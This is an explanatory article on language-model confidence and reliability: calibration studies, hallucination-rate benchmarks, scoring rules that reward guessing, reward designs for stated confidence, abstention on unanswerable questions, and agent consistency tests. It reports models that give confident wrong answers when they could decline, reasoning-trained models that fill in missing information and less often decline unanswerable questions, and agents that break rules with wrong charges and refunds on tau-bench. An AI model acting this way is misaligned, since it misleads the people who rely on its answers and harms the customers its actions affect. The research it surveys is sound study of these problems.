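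The percentages that more accurate models state therefore tend to be better at separating correct answers from errors, but this doesn't hold for every measure of confidence, as the Qwen3 series shows. In the last column, confidence is how many of ten further answers matched the original.

| Parameters | Accuracy | AUROC, stated percentage | AUROC, hedged wording | AUROC, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
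| 0.6 billion | 24.8% | 0.526 | 0.763 | 0.628 |
| 1.7 billion | 39.9% | 0.584 | 0.778 | 0.698 |
| 4 billion | 52.9% | 0.691 | 0.743 | 0.735 |
| 8 billion | 58.7% | 0.712 | 0.732 | 0.734 |
| 14 billion | 63.2% | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.768 |
| 32 billion | 69.7% | 0.689 | 0.705 | 0.817 |

Discrimination improved with model size up to 8 billion parameters for stated percentages, and up to the largest model for agreement. With hedged wording, the smallest models appeared to discriminate best. Tao and colleagues explain that small models often ignored the instructions, and the separate model that judged their wording gave these replies low confidence. Many of these replies were also wrong, so the low scores did pick out errors, but they reflected failures to follow instructions more than doubt about the answer.

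The choice of confidence signal can greatly change how many of a model's answers are usable. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested Qwen-7B on science questions, allowing at most 10% of accepted answers to be wrong. Only 0.9% of answers could be accepted when confidence was the average probability of the answer's tokens, compared with 46.3% when it came from asking the model to check its own answer. Self-checking brought only a modest gain on questions about common misconceptions, where another score based on token probabilities did better.

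### Self-knowledge or a shared sense of difficulty

A model's confidence can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones because it reflects that model's own strengths and weaknesses, or only because it reflects which questions are hard for language models in general. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tried to separate these explanations. They use "individuated metacognition" to mean a model's ability to judge its own chances on a particular question, without trying to solve it, beyond what a shared sense of difficulty would explain.

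The study tested 20 models on six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Before solving each problem, a model had to answer yes or no when asked if it could solve it without extra help, such as a background passage or a worked solution.

Moran and Whiting then compared the models in pairs. Suppose model A is confident that it can answer a question and model B is not. If their confidence reflects their own abilities, A should be right more often than B on such questions. Questions that both models consider easy, or both consider hard, don't count as evidence. For each pair, they correlated the difference in confidence with the difference in results, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

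The average correlation was 0.037 on SQuAD, a set of factual questions, and 0.025 on OmniMath, a set of olympiad mathematics problems. Even these small values can arise from differences between models. If model A is more accurate than model B overall and also answers yes more often, the correlation will be positive even if neither model's yes answers predict which questions it will get right. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every benchmark except MathBench, another mathematics test.

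The exception was pairs where only one model was trained in step-by-step reasoning. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often started solving it and based their reply on the attempt. In pairs where both models or neither had this training, the correlation was not statistically significant.

Other results pointed to a shared sense of difficulty. On SQuAD, a single common factor explained about 55% of the variation in the models' yes-or-no judgements. The models largely agreed on which questions were harder and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes. The researchers also asked one model for its judgement 20 times and used the share of yes answers as its confidence. In six of seven cases, the average judgement of all the models predicted the individual model's errors better than its own confidence did. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.622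 for its own judgements and 0.750 for the group's.

If models fail on mostly the same questions, there is little individual variation for a model to know about, and a shared sense of difficulty is a sensible guide to errors. A single factor also explained about 68% of the variation in which SQuAD questions the models got right. But the shared sense of difficulty was a weak guide on questions where the models disagreed substantially, which is where it mattered most. The correlation between the shared confidence factor and the shared performance factor was 0.23 on those questions, compared with 0.59 over all SQuAD questions.

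A yes-or-no answer may also hide information the model has, because it cannot distinguish a 60% chance of success from a 95% chance. Moran and Whiting found some evidence of this. They trained a simple classifier on features of the question and of the model's reasoning about its confidence, such as length and hedging words. On three of the six benchmarks, the classifier predicted errors better than the model's own judgement did, even with 20 samples. On the legal questions, its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.47 for the model's judgement.

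Moran and Whiting cite a study that points the other way, in which Binder and colleagues (2025) found that models with extra training could predict their own behaviour better than outside observers could. Both findings could be right, because that study concerns behaviour rather than correctness.

The practical implications are also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Selective prediction normally uses confidence that a model gives with or after its answer, when it has already attempted the problem. A study of introspection has to exclude that attempt as evidence, but a hospital can legitimately use it to decide which answers to check. Even confidence that only reflects how hard a question is for models in general can direct a doctor to the harder cases. The result is a bigger problem for systems that send each question to the most confident model, because they use confidence to identify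 the model better suited to the question.

### Errors that a model repeats

In the table above, agreement between repeated answers was the best signal for the largest Qwen3 model, but it misses errors that the model makes every time, such as naming Sydney as Australia's capital in the earlier example. In MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, researcher Kimia Hamidieh suggests asking other companies' models the same question, because a different answer from them is a sign of uncertainty that repeating the question to one model can't provide.

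Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turned this idea into a score. They measure how similar two answers are in meaning, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for equivalent. Let $\bar{s}_{\text{self}}$ be the average similarity among one model's own answers and $\bar{s}_{\text{cross}}$ the average similarity between its answers and those of the comparison models. The method then uses three quantities:

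$$\text{AU} = 1 - \bar{s}_{\text{self}}, \qquad \text{EU} = \bar{s}_{\text{self}} - \bar{s}_{\text{cross}}, \qquad \text{TU} = \text{AU} + \text{EU} = 1 - \bar{s}_{\text{cross}}.$$

Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) here means a model's disagreement with itself, epistemic uncertainty (EU) is its extra disagreement with other models, and total uncertainty (TU) is the sum of the two. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia always answers "Sydney", while three of four comparison models always answer "Canberra" and the fourth always answers "Sydney". The first model's AU is 0, so sampling it repeatedly gives no warning of the error. It disagrees with three of the four other models, so EU and TU are both 0.75. If it had always answered "Canberra", TU would have been 0.25.

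Calculating TU doesn't require more answers than ordinary repeated sampling. Hamidieh and colleagues compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five open models, which came from different companies and had 7 to 9 billion parameters each. TU had a higher average AUROC than AU on all ten tasks, which included factual questions, translation, summaries and mathematics. The largest gain was 0.15, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest AU, wrong answers had clearly higher EU than right ones, so the method detected some of the errors that repetition misses.

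The researchers also tested two larger commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. For GPT-4o, AUROC rose from 0.59 with AU to 0.70 with TU. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rose only from 0.53 to 0.58, so even the combined score was little better than chance at picking out the model's errors.

The benefit was smaller when users accepted most of the answers. At 80% coverage, TU raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 66.2% to 69.2% but lowered it on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 75.0% to 73.0%. Over the whole curve, TU lowered AURC on every task, from 0.304 to 0.206 on HotpotQA. The method therefore helps most when users can reject all but the answers with the least disagreement.

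*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found similar benefits using only two models at a time. Averaged over 15 pairs, its cross-model score gave higher accuracy than the answering model's own entropy at the same coverage, on both general-knowledge questions and school mathematics.

Disagreement between models is less informative when a question has many good answers. Two summaries of the same article can differ and both be accurate. Hamidieh and colleagues found disagreement most useful for questions with one right answer. Measuring disagreement can also miss errors that the models share, and models from different companies often learn from overlapping data.

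## How scoring and training affect confidence and declining to answer

A model that is less confident in its wrong answers may still give them instead of declining. Whether it declines depends partly on the tests its developers want it to do well on and the rewards they use in training. If neither penalizes wrong answers, guessing is the best policy, and a model can give both more right answers and more wrong ones. Rewards that take confidence into account can improve calibration with little loss of accuracy. Training models to reason at length often improves calibration on questions that have an answer, but it can make models less likely to decline questions that have none.

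### More right answers and more wrong ones

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a factual test that lets models decline. Their company, Artificial Analysis, compares AI models. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, with short answers such as a date or a number. Models had no web search or other tools, and the prompt told them to answer only if they were confident, because declining was better than being wrong. A separate model graded each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. If $c$ of $N$ responses are right and $i$ are wrong, the two main measures besides accuracy are

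$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{N}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{N-c}.$$

The hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5. The other columns follow from the published accuracies and hallucination rates.

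| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 63.6% | 43.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 72.6% | 43.4 |

Right and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 percentage points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, so the net score didn't change. If the only difference was that Fable 5.1 answered some questions that Fable 5 declined, it got half of them right. The totals don't show whether this happened, because the two models could also have differed on questions that both answered.

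Some of the answers may not have come from Fable 5.1, because Artificial Analysis used Anthropic's default fallback, which sends requests flagged by a safety filter to Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. Those two models wrote about 4% of the output across Artificial Analysis's main set of tests.

The nine-point rise in the hallucination rate overstates the change, because the rate's denominator shrinks as accuracy rises. If Fable 5.1 had answered 22.0% of all questions wrongly, as Fable 5 did, the hallucination rate would still have risen to 67.1%.

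Other pairs of models show that errors can rise even when accuracy improves. According to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026), Claude Opus 5 was seven percentage points more accurate than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Since Opus 5 was less accurate than Fable 5, the share of all questions it answered wrongly must have risen by at least about two percentage points.

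Google's Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, were almost equally accurate in results from Artificial Analysis, at 56% and 55%. But their hallucination rates differed. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a rate of 88% for the older model, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported a 38-point drop for the newer one. Wrong answers therefore fell from roughly 39% of all questions to 23%.

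The first results, from November 2025, also showed that the most accurate models were not the best at avoiding wrong answers. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39% each, but Grok 4 answered about 39% of the questions wrong and GPT-5 about 49%. Claude 4.1 Opus was right on 36% and wrong on only about 31%, which gave it the highest net score, 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) attributes the difference to the most accurate models' tendency to guess.

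Version 1.1 of the test, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions and leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with those above. The table combines results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with figures calculated from them.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
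| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 49% | 2–4% | 4% | at most 46 |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in this ranking, Carbon the highest net score and Argon the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Argon's net score was not among the top three, the lowest of which was 46. With its low hallucination rate, Argon would have been in the top three if its accuracy had been much above 49%. It was therefore at least 19 percentage points less accurate than Fable 5.1, but it gave far fewer wrong answers. When Fable 5.1 gave a full answer, it was right about three times in four, compared with more than nine times in ten for Carbon.

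### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests encourage developers to build models that guess. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average if it answers and none if it declines, so answering gives it a higher average score even if $p$ is 1%.

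If a wrong answer costs $t$ points, the expected score from answering is

$$p - t(1-p),$$

which is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{t}{1+t}.$$

A one-point penalty, as in AA-Omniscience, therefore makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence. A three-point penalty raises the threshold to 75%, and a nine-point penalty to 90%. Kalai and colleagues use the same rule but start from the threshold, $t$, and set the penalty at $t/(1-t)$.

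School examiners have long deducted points for wrong answers. The SAT, an American college entrance test, used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. A blind guess then earned an average of $0.2 - 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0$ points.

When OpenAI published "Why Language Models Hallucinate", it compared two of its models on its SimpleQA test. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24% of the questions, wrong on 75% and declined 1%. The newer one, GPT-5 thinking mini, was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and declined 52%. The older model scores higher on accuracy alone, but even a small penalty for wrong answers puts the newer one ahead.

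| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | o4-mini, per 100 questions | GPT-5 thinking mini, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 24 | 22 |
| 1/3 | 25% | −1 | 13 |
| 1 | 50% | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | 75% | −201 | −56 |

The tie between the two Fable models depends on the one-point penalty. By the same calculation, a three-point penalty would give Fable 5.1 about −4 and Fable 5 about −1, so both would do worse than a model that declined every question. On version 1.1, Fable 5.1 would beat Gemini 4 Carbon only if the penalty were less than about half a point. These comparisons assume that the models would give the same answers whatever the penalty, but a model told that the penalty was three points might decline more often.

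Kalai and colleagues therefore want each test question to state the penalty or the confidence threshold. Told to "answer only if confident", one model might answer at 51% confidence and another only at 95%, and a one-point penalty for wrong answers favours the first. With a stated threshold, evaluators can also check whether a model declines more often as the penalty for an error rises.

Kalai and colleagues trace errors to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, as well as to guessing. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but nearly all of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit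 for that answer.

### Objections to the scoring argument

The argument explains why a model might answer when it is uncertain, but not why it makes errors with high confidence. A model that gave Sydney a 95% chance of being Australia's capital would still answer "Sydney" under a nine-point penalty. Penalties also cannot make up for poor discrimination. If a model is right 70% of the time and has 70% confidence in every answer, it should answer everything under a one-point penalty and decline everything under a three-point penalty, and no penalty would lead it to withhold only its wrong answers.

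Another objection, made by Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield in *The Conversation* (2025), is that people would quickly abandon a chatbot that declined 30% of their questions. This may be a good reason for a consumer chatbot to keep guessing, but it is a much weaker one for a hospital system, because a doctor can take over the cases it declines. Artificial Analysis limits its case against guessing to factual questions, because in coding an attempt that might fail can still be useful.

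Scores that reward declining can rank a model highly even if it answers nothing. A model that declined every question in the first version of AA-Omniscience would have had a net score of zero, enough for fourth place out of 36 models. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it rare in practice. The lowest attempt rate of any model they tested was 42%.

A less obvious problem with Artificial Analysis' overall ranking is that a model can lose points by answering more questions correctly. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on version 1.1 a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Suppose Fable 5.1 learned the answers to another 1% of the questions, all of which it now declines, and made no new errors. Its accuracy would rise from 68% to 69%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from about 69% to 71%, because the same wrong answers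 would be a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The two measures' combined contribution to its ranking score would fall slightly, from 8.36 points to 8.35. Its net score, by contrast, would rise by a full point.

It is also hard to show that tests have caused models to guess, because developers change many things between releases. AA-Omniscience has penalized wrong answers since November 2025. In that time, the hallucination rates of Google's models fell sharply, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) cites lower hallucination as one reason for that model's gains in the overall ranking. But Anthropic's newer models answered more often and had higher hallucination rates than the ones they replaced. Training experiments, which change only the reward, are a better test of whether incentives matter.

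### What post-training does to calibration

Pretraining encourages calibrated token probabilities. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and A is right 70% of the time in cases that look the same to the model. In pretraining, the model's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. If it gives A a probability $q$, its expected score is

$$0.7\log q + 0.3\log(1-q),$$

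which is highest at $q=0.7$.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and receives rewards for them, has a different optimum. With one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, the expected reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.$$

This keeps rising until $q=1$. Before training, the model samples its answers with the original probabilities, so it is right $0.7^2 + 0.3^2$, or 58%, of the time, and its confidence is perfectly calibrated. After training, it always answers A with confidence 1, but is right only 70% of the time. Accuracy has risen by 12 percentage points, and expected calibration error (ECE) has risen from 0 to 0.3. In practice, developers usually limit this effect by penalizing a model for moving too far from its original probabilities.

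OpenAI reported a change in this direction in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, ECE rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. OpenAI calculated ECE from the probabilities the model gave to all four options of each question, not only the one it chose.

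Tao and colleagues found the opposite for Alibaba's Qwen3 series. Versions with post-training had lower ECE and higher AUROC than versions without it, across model sizes and for all three of their confidence signals. Qwen3 was the only series for which they included versions without post-training.

The two results can both be right, since they concern different models and different signals. OpenAI looked at the probabilities of the answer options, which pretraining trains directly. Tao and colleagues averaged token probabilities over a whole response, or used the confidence the model stated in words. A pretrained model has learned to continue text rather than follow instructions, so it may respond badly to a request for a short explanation, an answer and a percentage, even if its probabilities for the options are good. Higher accuracy after post-training could explain some of the fall in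 ECE, as it did between smaller and larger Qwen3 models, but it wouldn't by itself raise AUROC.

Post-training can therefore make the probabilities a model learned in pretraining less reliable while improving how well its answers convey uncertainty to users.

### Rewarding a model for its stated confidence

An ordinary right-or-wrong reward gives a model no reason to state its confidence honestly, since the number has no effect on the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier term. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and receives

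$$R = y - (q-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with confidence 1 earns 1 point, and a wrong one with confidence 1 loses a point. A wrong answer with confidence 0 earns nothing.

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The second term is smallest when $q=p$, so the model does best by reporting the true probability that its answer is right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.49 if the model reports a confidence of 0.7 and 0.40 if it reports 1.

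Some other scoring rules would reward deliberately wrong answers. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier term, a model with a 30% chance of being right would average about −0.31 points if it gave its best answer and stated 30% confidence. It would score zero if it deliberately gave a wrong answer and stated a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues avoid this by using a penalty with a fixed maximum.

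They used each reward to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a version of HotpotQA in which some questions lacked a passage needed to answer them.

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| With Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

The first row is what one would expect from a model that always states 100% confidence. Its ECE and Brier score both equal its error rate, and its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier term lowered accuracy by about one percentage point and removed almost all of the overconfidence.

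Always stating 62.1% confidence would have given an even lower ECE and a Brier score of about 0.24. The AUROC of 0.69 is better evidence because no constant confidence could reach it. But if ties are rare, a randomly chosen error would have higher confidence than a randomly chosen right answer almost a third of the time.

On mathematics problems, the Brier term reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The term also helped on kinds of questions the model hadn't trained on, where ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse than before training. The new reward also did better than a separate classifier that Damani and colleagues trained to estimate confidence afterwards.

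This method trains a model to report its uncertainty and leaves whoever deploys it to decide how much uncertainty to accept. *TruthRL* (2025) instead builds declining into the reward, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, the same scale as the AA-Omniscience net score. This reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The experiment supports the incentive argument more directly than any comparison of finished models, but the reward also fixes the threshold for answering at 50%. It therefore favors giving an answer with a 60% chance of being right, however serious an error would be.

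### Does reasoning improve calibration?

Developers often train reasoning models with a right-or-wrong reward. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) compared six reasoning models with similar models that lacked this training, on six datasets, and found that the reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. This result conflicts with the argument so far, which suggests that reasoning models should be overconfident.

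The researchers attribute the advantage to what the models do while reasoning, such as trying another approach or going back over a step. Calibration improved as the reasoning went on and worsened when the researchers removed these parts. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when examples in the prompt led them to reason in the same way. When a model runs into trouble during an attempt, it gets evidence about how difficult the question is, which it wouldn't have if it answered immediately.

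Tao and colleagues also found that reasoning models were better calibrated, with only modest gains in discrimination. In the models they examined closely, reasoning cut the share of highly overconfident predictions by more than 20%.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. The reasoning models they tested often stated more than 85% confidence, even in wrong answers, and deeper reasoning made them more overconfident. Asking the models to check their reasoning for mistakes before stating their confidence improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

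These findings conflict less than they appear to. Yoon and colleagues compared the calibration of reasoning models and other models, and a model can be better calibrated than its counterpart but still badly overconfident. Mei and colleagues also varied how long the same model reasoned. Some reasoning could help a model detect its mistakes, while further reasoning could add arguments for an answer it has already reached.

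The main test in *Don't Think Twice!* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) measures how well models can guess the confidence labels, from low to very high, that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives to findings in its reports. The paper is often cited as further evidence that long reasoning harms calibration, but this test does not measure calibration. Reasoning models guessed the right label 48.7% of the time, and larger reasoning budgets made them choose labels that were too high. Letting a model search for sources raised its accuracy to 89.3%.

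A model's estimate of climate scientists' confidence in a statement is different from its confidence in its own answer. A model could wrongly label a statement "very high" and still correctly report that it was unsure of the label. The study is better evidence that reasoning cannot replace missing information. The effect of the search supports this, since the correct label depends on what the experts wrote.

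The type of question may explain other differences between studies. Across all 80 models, Tao and colleagues found that average AUROC was over 10% higher in subjects they classed as reasoning-heavy, such as mathematics and physics, than in knowledge-heavy ones, such as law and history. Thinking longer lets a model check a calculation by redoing it, but doesn't help it check a date it only partly remembers. Accuracy also matters, since the ranking of thinking and non-thinking modes often reversed when Yang and colleagues controlled for it.

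### Questions with no answer

Calibration studies normally use questions with known answers, so they cannot show whether a model would decline a question that has none. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 models and 20 datasets. Some questions had unknown answers, some rested on a false premise, and others were too vague or lacked necessary information. It also included mathematics and science problems with essential details removed.

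Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models for reasoning reduced their ability to decline questions they shouldn't answer by 24% on average. The drop occurred even in mathematics and science, the focus of this training. Using larger models made little difference. A carefully written instruction made models decline more often, but the researchers don't think it solves the underlying problem.

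The reward probably explains why models answer questions that lack necessary information. Training problems in mathematics and coding nearly always have a right answer, so a model that declines one gets no reward. Suppose a problem gives a car's speed and asks how far it travelled, but leaves out the time. A model that assumes one hour is doing what its training encouraged, because filling in a gap sometimes earned a reward and declining never did. The Brier reward wouldn't fully fix this if every training question had an answer, because the model would never be trained on unanswerable questions.

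A model can therefore become better calibrated on ordinary questions while getting worse at recognizing unanswerable ones. Newer models still have trouble recognizing them, as GPT-6 Sol did with the unanswerable medical questions described earlier. Its accuracy and ECE on the whole test would not have revealed this problem, because few of the questions were unanswerable.

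## Do accurate systems give the same result each time?

Accurate systems often give different results from one run to the next. On tasks with many steps, even leading models can succeed once and then fail on the next run. They are more consistent on single questions, though many individual answers can change while the overall score stays steady. Inconsistency is a useful warning of error, but consistency is only weak evidence of correctness, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

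### Why the same request can produce different answers

A language model normally picks each token at random, with more probable tokens coming up more often. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. As in temperature scaling, a low temperature makes the most probable token even more likely. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same request should in principle produce the same text.

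In practice, the output can still vary. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the last digits. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Rabanser and colleagues point to this effect, to the way chips schedule their calculations, and to changes in how many requests a server processes together. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different token.

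Agents can magnify a small difference because each action affects what they see next. A slightly different search query brings up different pages, which lead the agent to different next steps. Web pages can also change between runs. Users can't set the temperature on some reasoning models, so Rabanser and colleagues ran those at their default settings, where random sampling may cause some of the variation.

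Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested how temperature affects agents that answer questions by searching a small set of texts. Each agent attempted 20 questions five times each. At temperature zero, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took essentially the same actions on every run, while GPT-5 averaged 1.4 different action sequences per question and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3. At 0.7, the averages were 1.7 for Claude, 2.2 for Gemini, 1.6 for GPT-5 and 3.3 for Llama. Accuracy differed by at most two percentage points between the two temperatures. The sample is small, but it shows that consistency can change a lot while accuracy barely changes.

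### Fifteen models on two agent tests

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models worked as agents on two tests, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that can require browsing the web, reading files or running code. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to book flights, change bookings or get refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

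Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then varied the conditions in three ways. They had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They introduced faults, such as time-outs, into 20% of tool calls. They also changed formats, for example by renaming data fields or writing dates differently. Robustness to each change is the accuracy under the new conditions divided by the ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

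The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness, and predictability (one minus the Brier score). It leaves out safety because an average would hide rare disasters. If safety were included, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% could still score well. Because the score excludes safety, a high score is no evidence that an agent's failures are harmless.

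The version of the paper published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning corrects a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated outcome consistency, which is whether an agent succeeds or fails in the same way on every run. Even the corrected score has the upward bias described earlier, because it uses only five runs per task. If $C$ is the true score and the $K$ runs are independent, the measured score averages

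$$C + \frac{1-C}{K}.$$

Solving for $C$ gives a simple correction. If $\hat{C}$ is the measured score, the estimate of the true one is

$$\frac{K\hat{C}-1}{K-1}.$$

A measured score of 0.60 from five runs therefore suggests a true score of about 0.50.

### Small gains in reliability

Over the 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both tests, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. This result is less favorable to the newer models than it may seem, because more accurate models start with an advantage on the Brier score, which makes up a third of the overall reliability score. The separate properties changed in different ways.

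| Property | τ-bench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Modest at best | Modest at best, generally lower than on τ-bench |
| Calibration | Severe overconfidence, with modest improvement in newer Claude models | Noticeably better, and much improved in recent models |
| Discrimination | Some improvement, but most models still near chance | Modest, and flat or worse in recent models |
| Robustness to rewording | Small losses for most leading models | Large losses for several models |
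| Robustness to faults and changed formats | Close to 1 | High |

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs vary more. Another explanation is that a weak model can be consistent by failing every time. For example, an agent that always fails on 80% of tasks and succeeds half the time on the rest has an accuracy of 10% and a true consistency score of 0.80. If an upgraded version always succeeds on 40% of tasks, succeeds half the time on another 40% and always fails on the remaining 20%, its accuracy rises to 60% but its consistency score falls to 0.60.

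The upgraded agent is more useful because its chance of succeeding at the same task five times in a row has risen from under 1% to 41%. Some models in the study were more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to the models repeatedly failing them. A consistency score is therefore hard to interpret without pass^k, which counts only repeated successes.

Higher accuracy can come with greater repeatability, even though the 15-model study found no dependable link between the two. In the test of 507 business tasks described earlier, Claude Opus 5 was both more accurate than Kimi-K3 and much more repeatable.

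Agents also varied in how they worked, tending to use the same mix of actions on each run but in a different order. If one run goes search, read, write and another goes read, search, write, the mix scores 1 because it is identical, but the order scores 0.33. Rabanser and colleagues see the gap as a weakness in planning. However, the order score can never be higher than the mix score, since any difference in the mix is also a difference in the sequence. Some gap is therefore inevitable, and only its size could be evidence about planning. Resource use varied too, especially on GAIA, where agents used very different amounts of computation on repeated runs of the same question.

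Calibration improved more than discrimination. Recent models, especially Claude models, became better at estimating how often they succeed, but on GAIA they didn't become better at predicting which tasks they would fail. On τ-bench, discrimination improved from a very low level, but for most models, accepting only the most confident answers worked no better than accepting answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

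Some of the overconfidence on the full τ-bench came from flaws in the test. When the researchers removed the 24 flawed tasks, calibration clearly improved, because the faulty answer keys had made some confident, correct agents look overconfident. Consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve. This makes sense for consistency, because an agent that gives the same right answer five times still counts as consistent if a faulty key marks it wrong every time.

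The high scores for handling faults may partly reflect an easy test. In the published pseudocode, the testing software retries a faulty call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so the agent would have to handle an error on about 2% of calls. Rabanser and colleagues also caution that the changes they tested cover only a few of the disruptions agents face in real use.

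Rewording caused more problems, particularly on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench limits the effect because it allows only a few actions, whereas an agent on GAIA that reads a question slightly differently may start an entirely different search. But the rewordings are not always equivalent to the original questions. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, and a rewording names both France and Paris, which solves the first two steps. Such changes could make a model look more robust than it is.

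The newest models were safer, breaking fewer rules on τ-bench. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models. These results depend on what GPT-4o classified as a violation in the records of each run.

### Tests with more consistent results

Other studies have found much more stable results. In *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, Singh and Vempati (2026) tested whether language models can write correct instructions for particle-physics software. They ran each of ten models five times on each of 28 tasks. Of the 280 combinations of model and task, 231 (82.5%) either passed all five runs or failed all five.

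On Rabanser and colleagues' scale, this result would give a measured consistency score between 0.83 and 0.89. But five runs can miss occasional failures. A model that succeeds on a task 90% of the time would get the same result on all five runs 59% of the time. Some of the stability also probably came from models failing the same task repeatedly. Eight of the tasks required the software's own command syntax, and a larger group of 42 models passed those only 30 times in 336 attempts.

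Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026) found even less variation in overall accuracy in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*. Scrum is a set of rules for organizing software projects. The researchers gave GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 the same 993 questions five times under each of three prompts. Average accuracy was roughly 90% to 97%, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points. The largest difference between two runs was 1.6 points.

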